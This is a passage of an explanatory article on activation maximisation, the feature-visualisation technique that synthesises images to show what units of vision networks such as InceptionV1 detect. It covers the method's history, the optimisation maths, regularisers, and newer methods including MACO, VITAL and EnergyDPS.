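# Explaining neural network decisions with synthetic inputs that maximise a feature

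## Features, activations and why researchers build synthetic inputs

Activation maximisation, which much of the literature calls feature visualisation, is a technique for studying neural networks. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and has a computer search for an artificial input, usually an image, that makes this part respond as strongly as possible. The resulting image often contains something recognisable, such as fur, wheels or eyes, and researchers use it to name what the part detects. Once they have named enough parts, they can describe a decision in ordinary words, for example, that the network labelled a photograph "dog" because it detected fur texture and a snout.

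Researchers want descriptions of this kind because nobody writes the rules by which a modern network classifies images. Engineers choose the network's layout, and a training procedure then adjusts millions of numbers inside it until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. The procedure does not specify what any internal part should detect, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

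### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each label it can assign. The most common classifier in this literature is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. These 150,528 numbers pass through 22 layers with adjustable parameters.

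Most of the layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of detectors, called channels, and applies each of them at every position of the grid below. At a given position the channel takes a small window of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w · p + b)

Here p is the list of numbers in the window, w is the list of weights, and b is a learned constant. One detector at one position is a neuron, and the number it outputs is its activation. A "unit" can be either a single neuron or a whole channel. One middle layer of InceptionV1 has 512 channels on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so one photograph produces 100,352 activations in that layer.

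At the top, the network averages each of 1,024 channels over the last, coarse grid and computes 1,000 different weighted sums of those averages. These sums are the logits, one for each label. A final step called softmax turns the logits z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and it is the network's answer.

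The labels come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that crowd workers checked against a list of categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in the full collection. The yearly contest built on it used 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. For the classification task, each photograph has one label, which names an object but not its location. The contest has 120 classes for dog breeds and no general "dog" class, so an explanation of "dog" is shorthand for an explanation of a breed such as "pomeranian" or "Labrador retriever". Because there are so many breeds, many units in a network trained on ImageNet respond to dogs, which is why dogs appear in so many of the published examples.

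Szegedy and colleagues won the 2014 contest with an ensemble of seven such networks. The correct label was missing from the ensemble's five best guesses for 6.67% of the test images. By the same measure, a single network run once on each image missed 10.07% of the validation images. InceptionV1 is small and old by now, but interpretability researchers kept returning to it. One reason, according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), is that its neurons seem unusually meaningful to people. This makes it convenient for demonstrations, but a method that works well on InceptionV1 may work less well on a network whose units are harder to interpret.

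### Units, features and concepts

Units respond to simple patterns in early layers and more elaborate ones in later layers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus examined an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. They found second-layer units that responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and third-layer units that responded to textures, such as mesh patterns. Some fourth-layer units responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer units responded to whole objects, such as keyboards or dogs in various poses.

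The later detectors are built from the earlier ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed the weights between units of InceptionV1 and reported that units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed into a unit for dog heads. A car unit in a middle layer receives strong positive weights from window units towards the top of its receptive field and from wheel units towards the bottom.

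A feature is the property of the input that a unit responds to. For example, one family of units in InceptionV1 responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each unit in the family responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues instead use "feature" for the number computed from the input. A feature can also involve several units. If a is the list of all activations in a layer, a researcher can choose a list of weights v and compute the combination v · a. Such a combination is called a direction, and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gives a direction whose synthetic image is a black-and-white mosaic.

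A concept, by contrast, is something people have. Someone with the concept "fur" can decide whether an animal they have never seen before is furry. A feature is whatever raises the activation, and it may or may not match a concept. Some units in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and blur on the other. Detecting this pattern is useful for finding the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background, but people have no everyday word for it, and these units at first puzzled Olah and colleagues.

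Researchers disagree about how often features line up with concepts. Olah and colleagues think most units, or else other directions in the same layer, can be understood with enough study. They also describe sceptical researchers who argue that networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns people cannot perceive, and that an apparent "ear detector" may be detecting something that only occurs alongside ears.

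### Three ways to find out what a network detected

Suppose a network labels a photograph "pomeranian". Someone who wants to rely on the network has to learn what it detected and judge whether that was a good reason for the label. The dog's face would be a good reason. If pomeranians in the training photographs mostly sat on carpets, detecting carpet might give the right answer nearly as often, but it would fail outdoors.

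One approach is to collect dataset examples. The researcher runs a large set of real images through the network, ranks them by how strongly they activate a given unit, and looks at the top few, commonly nine. Because the images are real, they show what the unit responds to in practice. The researcher can also look at lower-ranked images that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all.

Attribution estimates how much each pixel or feature contributed to one output for one image. Researchers usually show the result as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image. Zeiler and Fergus tested this directly by sliding a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball and recording the classifier's output at each position. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions, but became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view. The face was evidently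 important for this photograph, but the test does not establish what about the face mattered. A unit for fur, for eyes or for the arrangement of eyes and nose could have produced the same result.

In activation maximisation, the researcher starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the chosen unit's activation. The result, called a maximising input, describes the unit in general. It contains no information about any particular photograph, so the researcher still needs attribution to find which units mattered in a particular decision.

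### Why synthesise an image instead of finding one

It can be hard to tell what a unit responds to from the photographs that activate it, because each photograph contains many things. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. Nobody can tell from the picture alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Zeiler and Fergus found a real case in which the image patches that most activated a fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common. They then projected the unit's activation back onto the pixels that produced it and found that the shared element was grass in the background.

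More photographs do not always help identify what a unit responds to, because some things nearly always occur together. If the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show a dog facing the camera, the unit might respond to the eye alone or to the whole face. Both explanations fit all nine photographs and would fit most of the next ninety, because photographs rarely show a dog's eye without its face.

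Unlike a photograph, a synthetic image starts as noise, with neither an eye nor a face in it, and the optimiser changes pixels only in ways that raise the activation. If the unit responds to eyes alone, adding a muzzle does not raise the activation, so the finished image should contain eyes and little else. If the unit needs the whole face, the muzzle should appear as well. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, use the same example of an eye and a face to explain why people think synthetic images give information about causes. *Feature Visualization* makes the general claim that optimisation separates the things that cause a response from the things that merely accompany those causes.

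Synthetic inputs also have practical advantages. So many images are possible that the most informative one for a unit may not exist in any collection. Researchers can synthesise inputs even when they have the network but not its training data. They can also optimise for images that a collection may not contain, such as one that activates two chosen units at once.

The causal argument is good but weaker in practice. An unconstrained search tends to produce noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person, so researchers add regularisers, which are constraints that keep the image closer to natural ones. Some of what appears in the picture may then come from the constraint. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that a function's maximum does not describe the rest of the function. Several different things may activate a unit, and the optimiser finds one of them. Dataset examples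 are better at exposing such cases, so Olah and colleagues use synthetic images to establish a cause and photographs to check what else the unit responds to. Synthetic images also do not guarantee that the people viewing them gain causal understanding. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested people, maximising inputs helped them about as much as dataset examples did.

### Where the method came from

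Neuroscientists spent half a century looking for the preferred stimuli of brain cells, the images that make a cell fire most, before anyone applied the idea to deep networks. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for an edge at a particular angle. They could only try pictures they had thought of. With an artificial network, a researcher can use calculus to find how each pixel affects the activation, and then change the image to increase it.

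Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned this into a method and gave it the name activation maximisation. They had considered simply taking the training images with the highest activation, but saw no good way to decide how many to keep, or to tell which part of each image was responsible. So they posed an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

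Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x. The condition fixes the overall magnitude of the pixel values at ρ, so that the search cannot increase the activation merely by scaling up the whole image. The networks were small and were trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, the team started the search from nine random images and was surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units trained on digits gave shapes like distorted digits, and some units trained on natural patches gave corners. The team also fed each unit's pattern to the other units, and it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

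With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer all reached the same answer. Erhan and colleagues suspected that their success had depended on simple data, and they doubted that one picture could sum up a high-level unit when images were large. They also noted that, as is still the case, the method produces a feature but people must decide which real examples fit it.

Neuroscientists have since borrowed the computational version. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes experiments with "digital twins", networks fitted to predict the activity of cells in a macaque's visual cortex. The researchers used gradient ascent on these models to make images that should excite each cell most, and others that should excite it least. Brain cells can't always be described simply either. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture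 manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this approach to convolutional image classifiers, and covered both images of whole classes and saliency maps. The approach reached a wide public in June 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka of Google published *Inceptionism*, a blog post named after the Inception architecture. They started from noise and adjusted the image to raise the network's response for "banana" until banana shapes appeared. This worked only once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They also started from photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected, so that a cloud that looked faintly like a bird became a detailed bird.

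The most instructive images in the post are of dumbbells, all of which have a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network might never have been trained on a photograph of a dumbbell without someone holding it. If so, the optimiser added the arm because it had become part of what raised the network's response for "dumbbell". A viewer can recognise the arm as a mistake only by already knowing that it isn't part of a dumbbell, because nothing in the images shows this.

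## Computing an image that maximises a feature

Every maximising input is the solution to an optimisation problem. Most researchers pose the problem in this form:

x* = arg max [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is the image, as a list of pixel values, and f(x) is the number the researcher wants to make large, such as a unit's activation. R(x) is the regulariser, a number that grows as the image becomes less natural by some chosen measure. The constant λ sets how heavily R(x) counts against f(x). Only f depends on the network. The researcher chooses R and λ, and these choices can change the resulting image a great deal.

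### The search, step by step

No formula gives the solution for a real network, so the computer searches for it by gradient ascent. In the notation above, the update that Nguyen and colleagues describe is:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂f(xₜ)/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R(xₜ)/∂x

The search starts from x₀, an image of random noise. The computer runs this image through the network and records the activation. It then works back through the layers to compute the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives the rate at which the activation would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The computer adds this gradient, multiplied by a small step size ε₁, to the image to raise the activation. It also subtracts the penalty's gradient, multiplied by a small step size ε₂, to keep the penalty down. It repeats these steps with the new image until the activation reaches a chosen level or a fixed number of steps have passed. Researchers find suitable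 values for ε₁ and ε₂ by trial and error.

Activation maximisation involves the same kind of calculation as training a network, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, so a better image may exist. Searches that start from different noise still often end in similar images, so researchers who want variety have to add a term to the objective that rewards it.

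### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a unit computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so without a penalty both pixels would grow without limit. Subtracting the penalty 0.5(x₁² + x₂²) from f changes the gradient to (3 − x₁, 4 − x₂). If each step adds half the gradient, the search goes from (0, 0) to (1.5, 2), then to (2.25, 3) and (2.625, 3.5), and converges to (3, 4), where the gradient is zero. The second pixel ends up brighter because its weight is larger.

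Suppose the researcher uses the penalty 0.5x₁² + 2x₂² instead. The gradient is (3 − x₁, 4 − 4x₂), and the solution is (3, 1). The first pixel is now three times as bright as the second, although the network has not changed. Someone who saw only this picture would wrongly conclude that the unit responds mainly to the first pixel.

The step size also matters. Under the second penalty, steps of half the gradient make the second pixel alternate between 0 and 2 indefinitely, while steps of a quarter of the gradient bring it to 1 immediately.

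The first penalty, a multiple of the sum of squared pixel values, is an L2 penalty. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used it to make images of whole ImageNet classes. This penalty treats all pixels alike, so in the example it keeps the ratio between the two weights. Most later regularisers are more like the second penalty. Researchers deliberately make them penalise some patterns more than others, because some patterns are much rarer in photographs.

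### What to maximise

The choice of f determines what the image shows. If f is a single neuron, the pattern appears at one place in the image. If f is a whole channel, activations at every position count, and the pattern tends to repeat across the image. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its images. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead maximised the sum of squared activations in a layer, which amplified whatever the layer already detected in a photograph.

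Some newer image classifiers are transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. For these, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats the entries at the same position in every patch's list as a channel.

The target can also be a direction v in a layer's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises (a(x) · v) / ‖a(x)‖, where a(x) is the list of those activations. Dividing by their overall size favours images that produce activations in similar proportions to v, rather than just large activations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the sum of several neurons that contributed to one prediction. *SALVE* (2025) maximises features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a few active features out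 of a large set. The gradient passes back through both networks to the pixels.

For a whole class, the researcher can maximise either the logit or the probability. Most choose the logit, because the probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes. Suppose a network gives "pomeranian" a logit of 2 and each of the other 999 classes a logit of −10. The softmax probability of "pomeranian" is then 99%. If its logit rises to 10 but the other logits rise to 5, its probability falls to 13%. Maximising the probability can therefore remove evidence for other classes without adding much that looks like a pomeranian. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* gave this reason for using logits and reported that optimising probabilities gave poor images.

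The explanation may be incomplete. *Feature Visualization* also found that maximising logits gave better images than maximising probabilities, but raised the possibility that softmax is harder to optimise through. Probabilities also have an advantage for showing what distinguishes one class from the others. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the "hartebeest" class. An image that maximises its logit is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike, whereas maximising the probability favours features that only the hartebeest has. Anyone interpreting the image therefore needs to know which target the researcher used.

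### Why an unconstrained search gives noise

Nguyen and colleagues show an image that gradient ascent produced from noise, without a regulariser, to maximise the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network labelled the image "bell pepper", but it still looked like noise. Starting from a photograph can produce an adversarial example, such as a slightly altered photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

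The noise is mostly high-frequency, meaning that the values rise and fall over a few pixels. Photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, which are gradual changes over larger areas. Training only requires the network to give sensible outputs on photographs, so its responses to other images can be arbitrary. A search that can change every pixel independently easily produces images unlike photographs. Some high-frequency patterns may also help the network predict labels on ordinary images.

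The network's layout also contributes to the noise. In many layers the detector's window moves two pixels at a time. If the window is three pixels wide, every second pixel falls inside two windows and the pixels between fall inside one. The gradient is therefore systematically larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, and every step of the search adds a faint checkerboard to the image. Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of activations, have a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* considers this an important part of the cause but does not claim to explain the noise fully.

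### Penalties and random transformations

The most direct remedy is to penalise high frequencies. Total variation, a common penalty, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and a row with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore favours a single edge over rapid alternation, but it favours a uniform row even more, so it also weakens edges that the unit responds to. Blurring the image slightly at every step also suppresses high frequencies and weakens these edges. A bilateral filter smooths flat areas but mostly preserves edges.

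Another remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, by shifting it a few pixels, rotating it slightly or changing its size. The objective becomes the average activation over these transformations:

x* = arg max E_τ [ f(τ(x)) ]

Here τ is one random transformation and E is the average. A checkerboard that activates the unit only when it lines up with the network's grid loses its effect after a one-pixel shift. An eye that activates the unit still does so after the same shift, so the search keeps it. *Probing the Probes* reports that maximising a direction without these transformations often gives high-frequency artefacts. The two remedies work well together, and *SALVE* combines random transformations with an L2 penalty and total variation.

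### Searching in frequencies instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, patterns of light and dark that repeat across it at different spacings and angles. The Fourier transform converts pixels into a list of these waves, and its inverse converts the list back into pixels. *Feature Visualization* lets the optimiser change the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z is the list of wave coefficients that the optimiser changes, w is a fixed scale for each frequency, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The scales are large for low frequencies and small for high ones, as in photographs. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with twice the scale moves four times as far in each step, because doubling the scale doubles both the gradient of the wave's coefficient and the effect of changing that coefficient on the image. Broad shapes therefore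 develop faster than fine noise.

Colours need a similar correction. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, but an unconstrained search can push them apart and produce garish colours. *Feature Visualization* measured the correlation between the colours in the training set and used it to define uncorrelated colour coordinates.

Changing coordinates in this way is called preconditioning. It changes the path of the search, and so possibly the local maximum at which it ends. It is not a penalty, because every image remains reachable and has the same activation as before. *Feature Visualization* could not determine whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The images kept improving with many more steps, so the searches had evidently not finished. But with all other regularisers turned off, preconditioning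 did seem to reduce high-frequency patterns.

The article's recipe from 2017 combines these coordinates with random transformations, and later work often uses it as the baseline. It runs for 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coefficient, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the computer does the following to the image before it measures the activation:

1. It pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
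2. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. It multiplies the size by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. It rotates the image by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. It shifts the image again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops off the padding.

Zhu and Cangelosi used a similar method with 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and one transformer. For the "ladybug" logit, all four networks produced red and black spotted patterns. MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat one motif many times, while the transformer's images were more abstract and had no clear outlines. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies the basic approach to a newer target, sparse-autoencoder features, with synthetic images of 128 by 128 pixels.

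### Learned image generators

Penalties and Fourier coordinates mostly fix local statistics, such as the relation between a pixel and its neighbours, and do little for the overall composition. Images for "bell pepper" often show scattered pieces of shiny green skin but no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible explanations. The network may have learned only the skin, which is enough to recognise most peppers, or it may be easier for the search to add another patch of skin than to assemble a whole pepper.

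A learned generator solves the problem of composition. It is a second network, trained on real photographs, that turns a short code into a realistic image. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code h has 4,096 numbers and the generator G learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a layer of CaffeNet. The optimiser changes the code and never touches the pixels:

h* = arg max [ f(G(h)) − R(h) ]

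Each step of the search runs forward through the generator and the network under study, then back through both. The search is limited to images the generator can produce. The results are far more realistic than those of earlier methods but lack variety. They resemble the nine real photographs that activate the unit most. A later version produced more varied images by adding a learned prior on the codes and a little random noise at each step.

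Newer methods use large text-to-image models. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion so that the resulting image activates the chosen neurons. It also produces a description in words.

Generators also make it harder to tell whether a network responds to a whole bell pepper or only to its skin. A generator trained on photographs of whole peppers tends to draw whole peppers, even for a network that responds only to the skin, so the composition may come entirely from the generator. Several groups have therefore looked for constraints that make images legible without a generator.

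### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. These images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs, a difference the team did not see with older networks such as VGG.

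Their method, MACO, removes the optimiser's control over how much energy each frequency gets. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes each magnitude r at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

Fel and colleagues left the phases free because earlier experiments had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase. This halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to tune λ. MACO needs only two random transformations, added noise and a crop covering about a quarter of the image, and runs for 256 steps. It can also fade out parts of the image that received little gradient during the search, so that viewers do not try to interpret leftover noise.

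In tests on three networks, MACO came out ahead of the Fourier method from 2017 on every measure:

- Its images were closer to real photographs of the same class inside the network's own layers, with a distance of 1,097 against 1,817 for one of the transformers.
- They did slightly better on FID, a standard measure of how far the overall statistics of two sets of images differ, where lower is better. For the same transformer the scores were 242 and 258.
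- Other classifiers recognised them more often. Six classifiers gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, and to between 20% and 64% of the Fourier images.

Fel and colleagues also tested 174 people. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the copy that activated a given class more. The odds of a correct choice were about twice as high with MACO images as with no images, and about two and a half times as high when the images had no fading. The Fourier images gave no significant improvement over no images. All the units in this test were classes in the output layer, so the result does not extend to units inside the network.

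### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

MACO fixes the frequencies of an image but not its content, and its images can still repeat one motif many times. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) address this in *VITAL* by looking for an image that produces activations distributed like those of real photographs, rather than one that maximises a feature.

The researcher first picks about 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training images of that class, and for a unit inside the network they are the image patches that activate it most. The computer then sorts the activations in each channel by size and compares those of the synthetic image with those of the references. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the synthetic image, and the sorted values for the references are 2, 4 and 9. The targets for 5, 3 and 1 are then 9, 4 and 2. The average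 squared difference, (16 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 6, is the loss that the optimiser reduces.

This fixes how much of the channel's pattern the image should contain, but not where. If photographs of a dog strongly activate an eye detector at only two positions, an image with forty eyes has a high loss.

Reference photographs also contain irrelevant things. For example, many references for a beak unit include grass, which plain matching would reproduce. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which measures how much that activation contributes to the target unit.

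Görgün and colleagues tested whether the network gives each class image its intended label, and whether CLIP does so too. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, the results were as follows:

| Method | Correct label from ResNet50 | Correct label from CLIP | FID (lower is closer to photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
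| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses feature statistics but can only make images of classes. CLIP recognised the VITAL images almost as often as real photographs. The FID score is weaker evidence, because VITAL optimises something close to what FID measures.

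The low scores for MACO are hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognised most of its images. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, and size alone makes a large difference. ResNet50 recognised only 2.1% of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods.

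People also did better with VITAL. In one study, 58 participants described images in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL images were closer to the true class than those of MACO or DeepInversion images. Another 42 participants did a task like that of Fel and colleagues, on nine units inside ResNet50. They chose correctly in 95.2% of cases with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. VITAL still handles complex scenes poorly, such as those for "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner", and it loses local detail. It takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

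### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of maximising

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask how the distribution of natural images would change if images that activate the feature became more common. They argue that a single best image is the wrong thing to look for.

Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) the activation it produces. Zhou and colleagues look for a new distribution q whose average activation is at least some chosen level, and which otherwise stays as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is:

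q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

Here β grows with the chosen level of activation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose 90% of photographs give an activation of 0, 9% give an activation of 2 and 1% give an activation of 4. With β = 0.5, the shares become 74%, 20% and 6%. With β = 2, the photographs with an activation of 4 make up 84%. As β grows further, only the images with the highest activation remain, and the method becomes activation maximisation.

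The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). Choosing a regulariser therefore amounts to assuming that natural images follow a distribution proportional to exp(−λR(x)). For the second penalty in the two-pixel example, the assumption is that the second pixel varies half as much as the first. For total variation, it is that smooth images are the most natural, which is only roughly true. Zhou and colleagues add that the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one, so even a good prior does not guarantee a representative picture.

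Zhou and colleagues draw images from q with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes a little at each step. At every step, their method, EnergyDPS, predicts the finished image, computes the feature's activation for that prediction, and shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation. Unlike DEXTER, it uses no text prompt. They object to prompts because many features have no good description in words, so a search over prompts may never reach the right images.

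An experiment compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, a method that optimises prompts, on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. All three methods were tuned to produce similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a concept, without knowing which method had made them. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, and both AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest. On an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33.

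These results show that the images are clearer, but not that viewers named the features correctly, since the features have no known labels to check against. The study also did not include VITAL. EnergyDPS is slower than direct optimisation and needs more memory.

### How much of the picture comes from the constraint

All of these methods fall between no constraint on the image and a very strong one. Without a constraint, everything in the image is there because it raises the activation, but people can't interpret the result. A very strong constraint makes the image look like a photograph, but, like a dataset example, it may then contain things that don't raise the activation.

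Fel and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by removing components of MACO one at a time. The full method produced images with an average logit of 5.1. Without the fading, crops and added noise, the average logit rose to 11.7, but the distance from real photographs also grew, from 572 to 707.

The loss of activation can be so large that "maximising input" is a misleading name. The supplement to *VITAL* compares synthetic images for 90 units inside ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. MACO images activated the unit more than the photograph did in only about 26% of comparisons, Fourier images in about 31%, and VITAL images in 56%, even though VITAL does not maximise the activation directly.

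Two further experiments with VITAL changed the constraint but not the network. In the first, Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references. CLIP's recognition rate for the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, so the pictures had changed, but ResNet50 still gave the intended label to 99.9% of them. The network's own label is therefore not enough to tell whether the references have distorted the picture.

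In the second experiment, on the mushroom class "agaric", plain matching produced an image of a whole mushroom. With relevance scores, the image showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spores, which suggests that the classifier made little use of the stem. The whole mushroom is easier for a person to recognise, but the partial one is probably closer to what the network detects. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network.

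The same trade-off affects the search for faults, because a constraint that favours natural images tends to remove things that photographs rarely contain, even if the network relies on them. Fel et al. and Zhou et al. both acknowledge this limitation of their own methods. A researcher can partly guard against it by making several images of the same unit under different constraints. Whatever appears in all of them is more likely to come from the network than something that appears under only one constraint, which may be a product of that constraint.

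## Turning the images into a description of the feature

Even if everything in a maximising input comes from the network, a person still has to name the feature it shows. The name goes beyond the image because it implies how the unit will respond to other images. Someone who calls a unit a "fur detector" is predicting that it will respond strongly to a bear or a fur coat and weakly to a hairless dog, before anyone has shown it those images. Several names usually fit the same image but imply different predictions, so researchers need ways to choose between them.

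### The unit that looked like a dog's head

*Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1. The ordinary maximising input for this unit contains eyes, and all its curved edges bend downwards. A viewer who saw only this image could reasonably conclude that the unit detects the top of a dog's head.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then made several images for the unit at once, adding a term to the objective that makes the images differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. Neither eyes nor the outline of a head was therefore necessary to activate the unit, which left the texture of fur as the obvious candidate.

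Photographs broadly confirmed this. The dataset examples for the unit mostly show dog fur, but one shows a spoon whose colour and texture are close enough to fur to activate it. Since the spoon has no fur, "fur texture" is a better name than "fur", and "dog" would be worse than either. Even "fur texture" is approximate, and whether it is a good reason to label a photograph "dog" is a separate question.

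### The diversity term

The extra term compares images by their Gram matrices, which researchers had already used to transfer the style of one picture to another. For one image, let aᵢ(x, y) be the activation of channel i at position (x, y) in a layer. The entry of the Gram matrix for channels i and j is:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions

The entry is large when both channels are active at the same positions. Because of the sum, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where in the image they occur. The diversity term for a set of images is then:

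D = − Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ (Gₘ · Gₙ) / (‖Gₘ‖ ‖Gₙ‖)

Here m and n are two images in the set, and each matrix is written as a single list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The optimiser maximises D together with the unit's activation.

Suppose a layer has four positions and only two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. An image with fur everywhere and an eye at one position has the Gram entries 4, 1, 1 and 1. Moving the eye to another position leaves these entries unchanged, so the two images have a similarity of 1 and the diversity term does not improve. An image with fur and no eye has the entries 4, 0, 0 and 0, and its similarity to the first image is about 0.92, so removing the eye improves the diversity term. This may not be worthwhile if the unit responds to eyes, because it also lowers the activation,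 but it leaves the activation unchanged if the unit responds only to fur.

The same arithmetic can also add details that the unit ignores. If the optimiser starts with two images of plain fur, it can improve the diversity term by adding an eye to one of them, even if eyes have no effect on the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports that the pressure to differ produces unrelated artefacts, such as eyes. What is missing from the images is therefore safer evidence than what appears in them. If some of the images activate the unit strongly without eyes, the unit does not need eyes. An eye that appears in only one or two images may be an artefact.

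The diversity term can also divide a feature in ways that people would not. For a unit in a later layer that responds to balls, the diverse images show several types of ball but do not neatly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. This is because the term rewards any difference between images, whether or not it matches a difference between kinds of object. The term can still reveal real variety in what a unit responds to, as with one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

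### One image for each type of input

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, took the variety from photographs instead. They had noticed that each ImageNet class contains several types of picture. Bell peppers, for example, may be red or green, whole or cut open, alone or in groups. They suspected that a search for "bell pepper" in general draws pieces of different types in different parts of the image. Their method gives each type its own search:

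1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each image.
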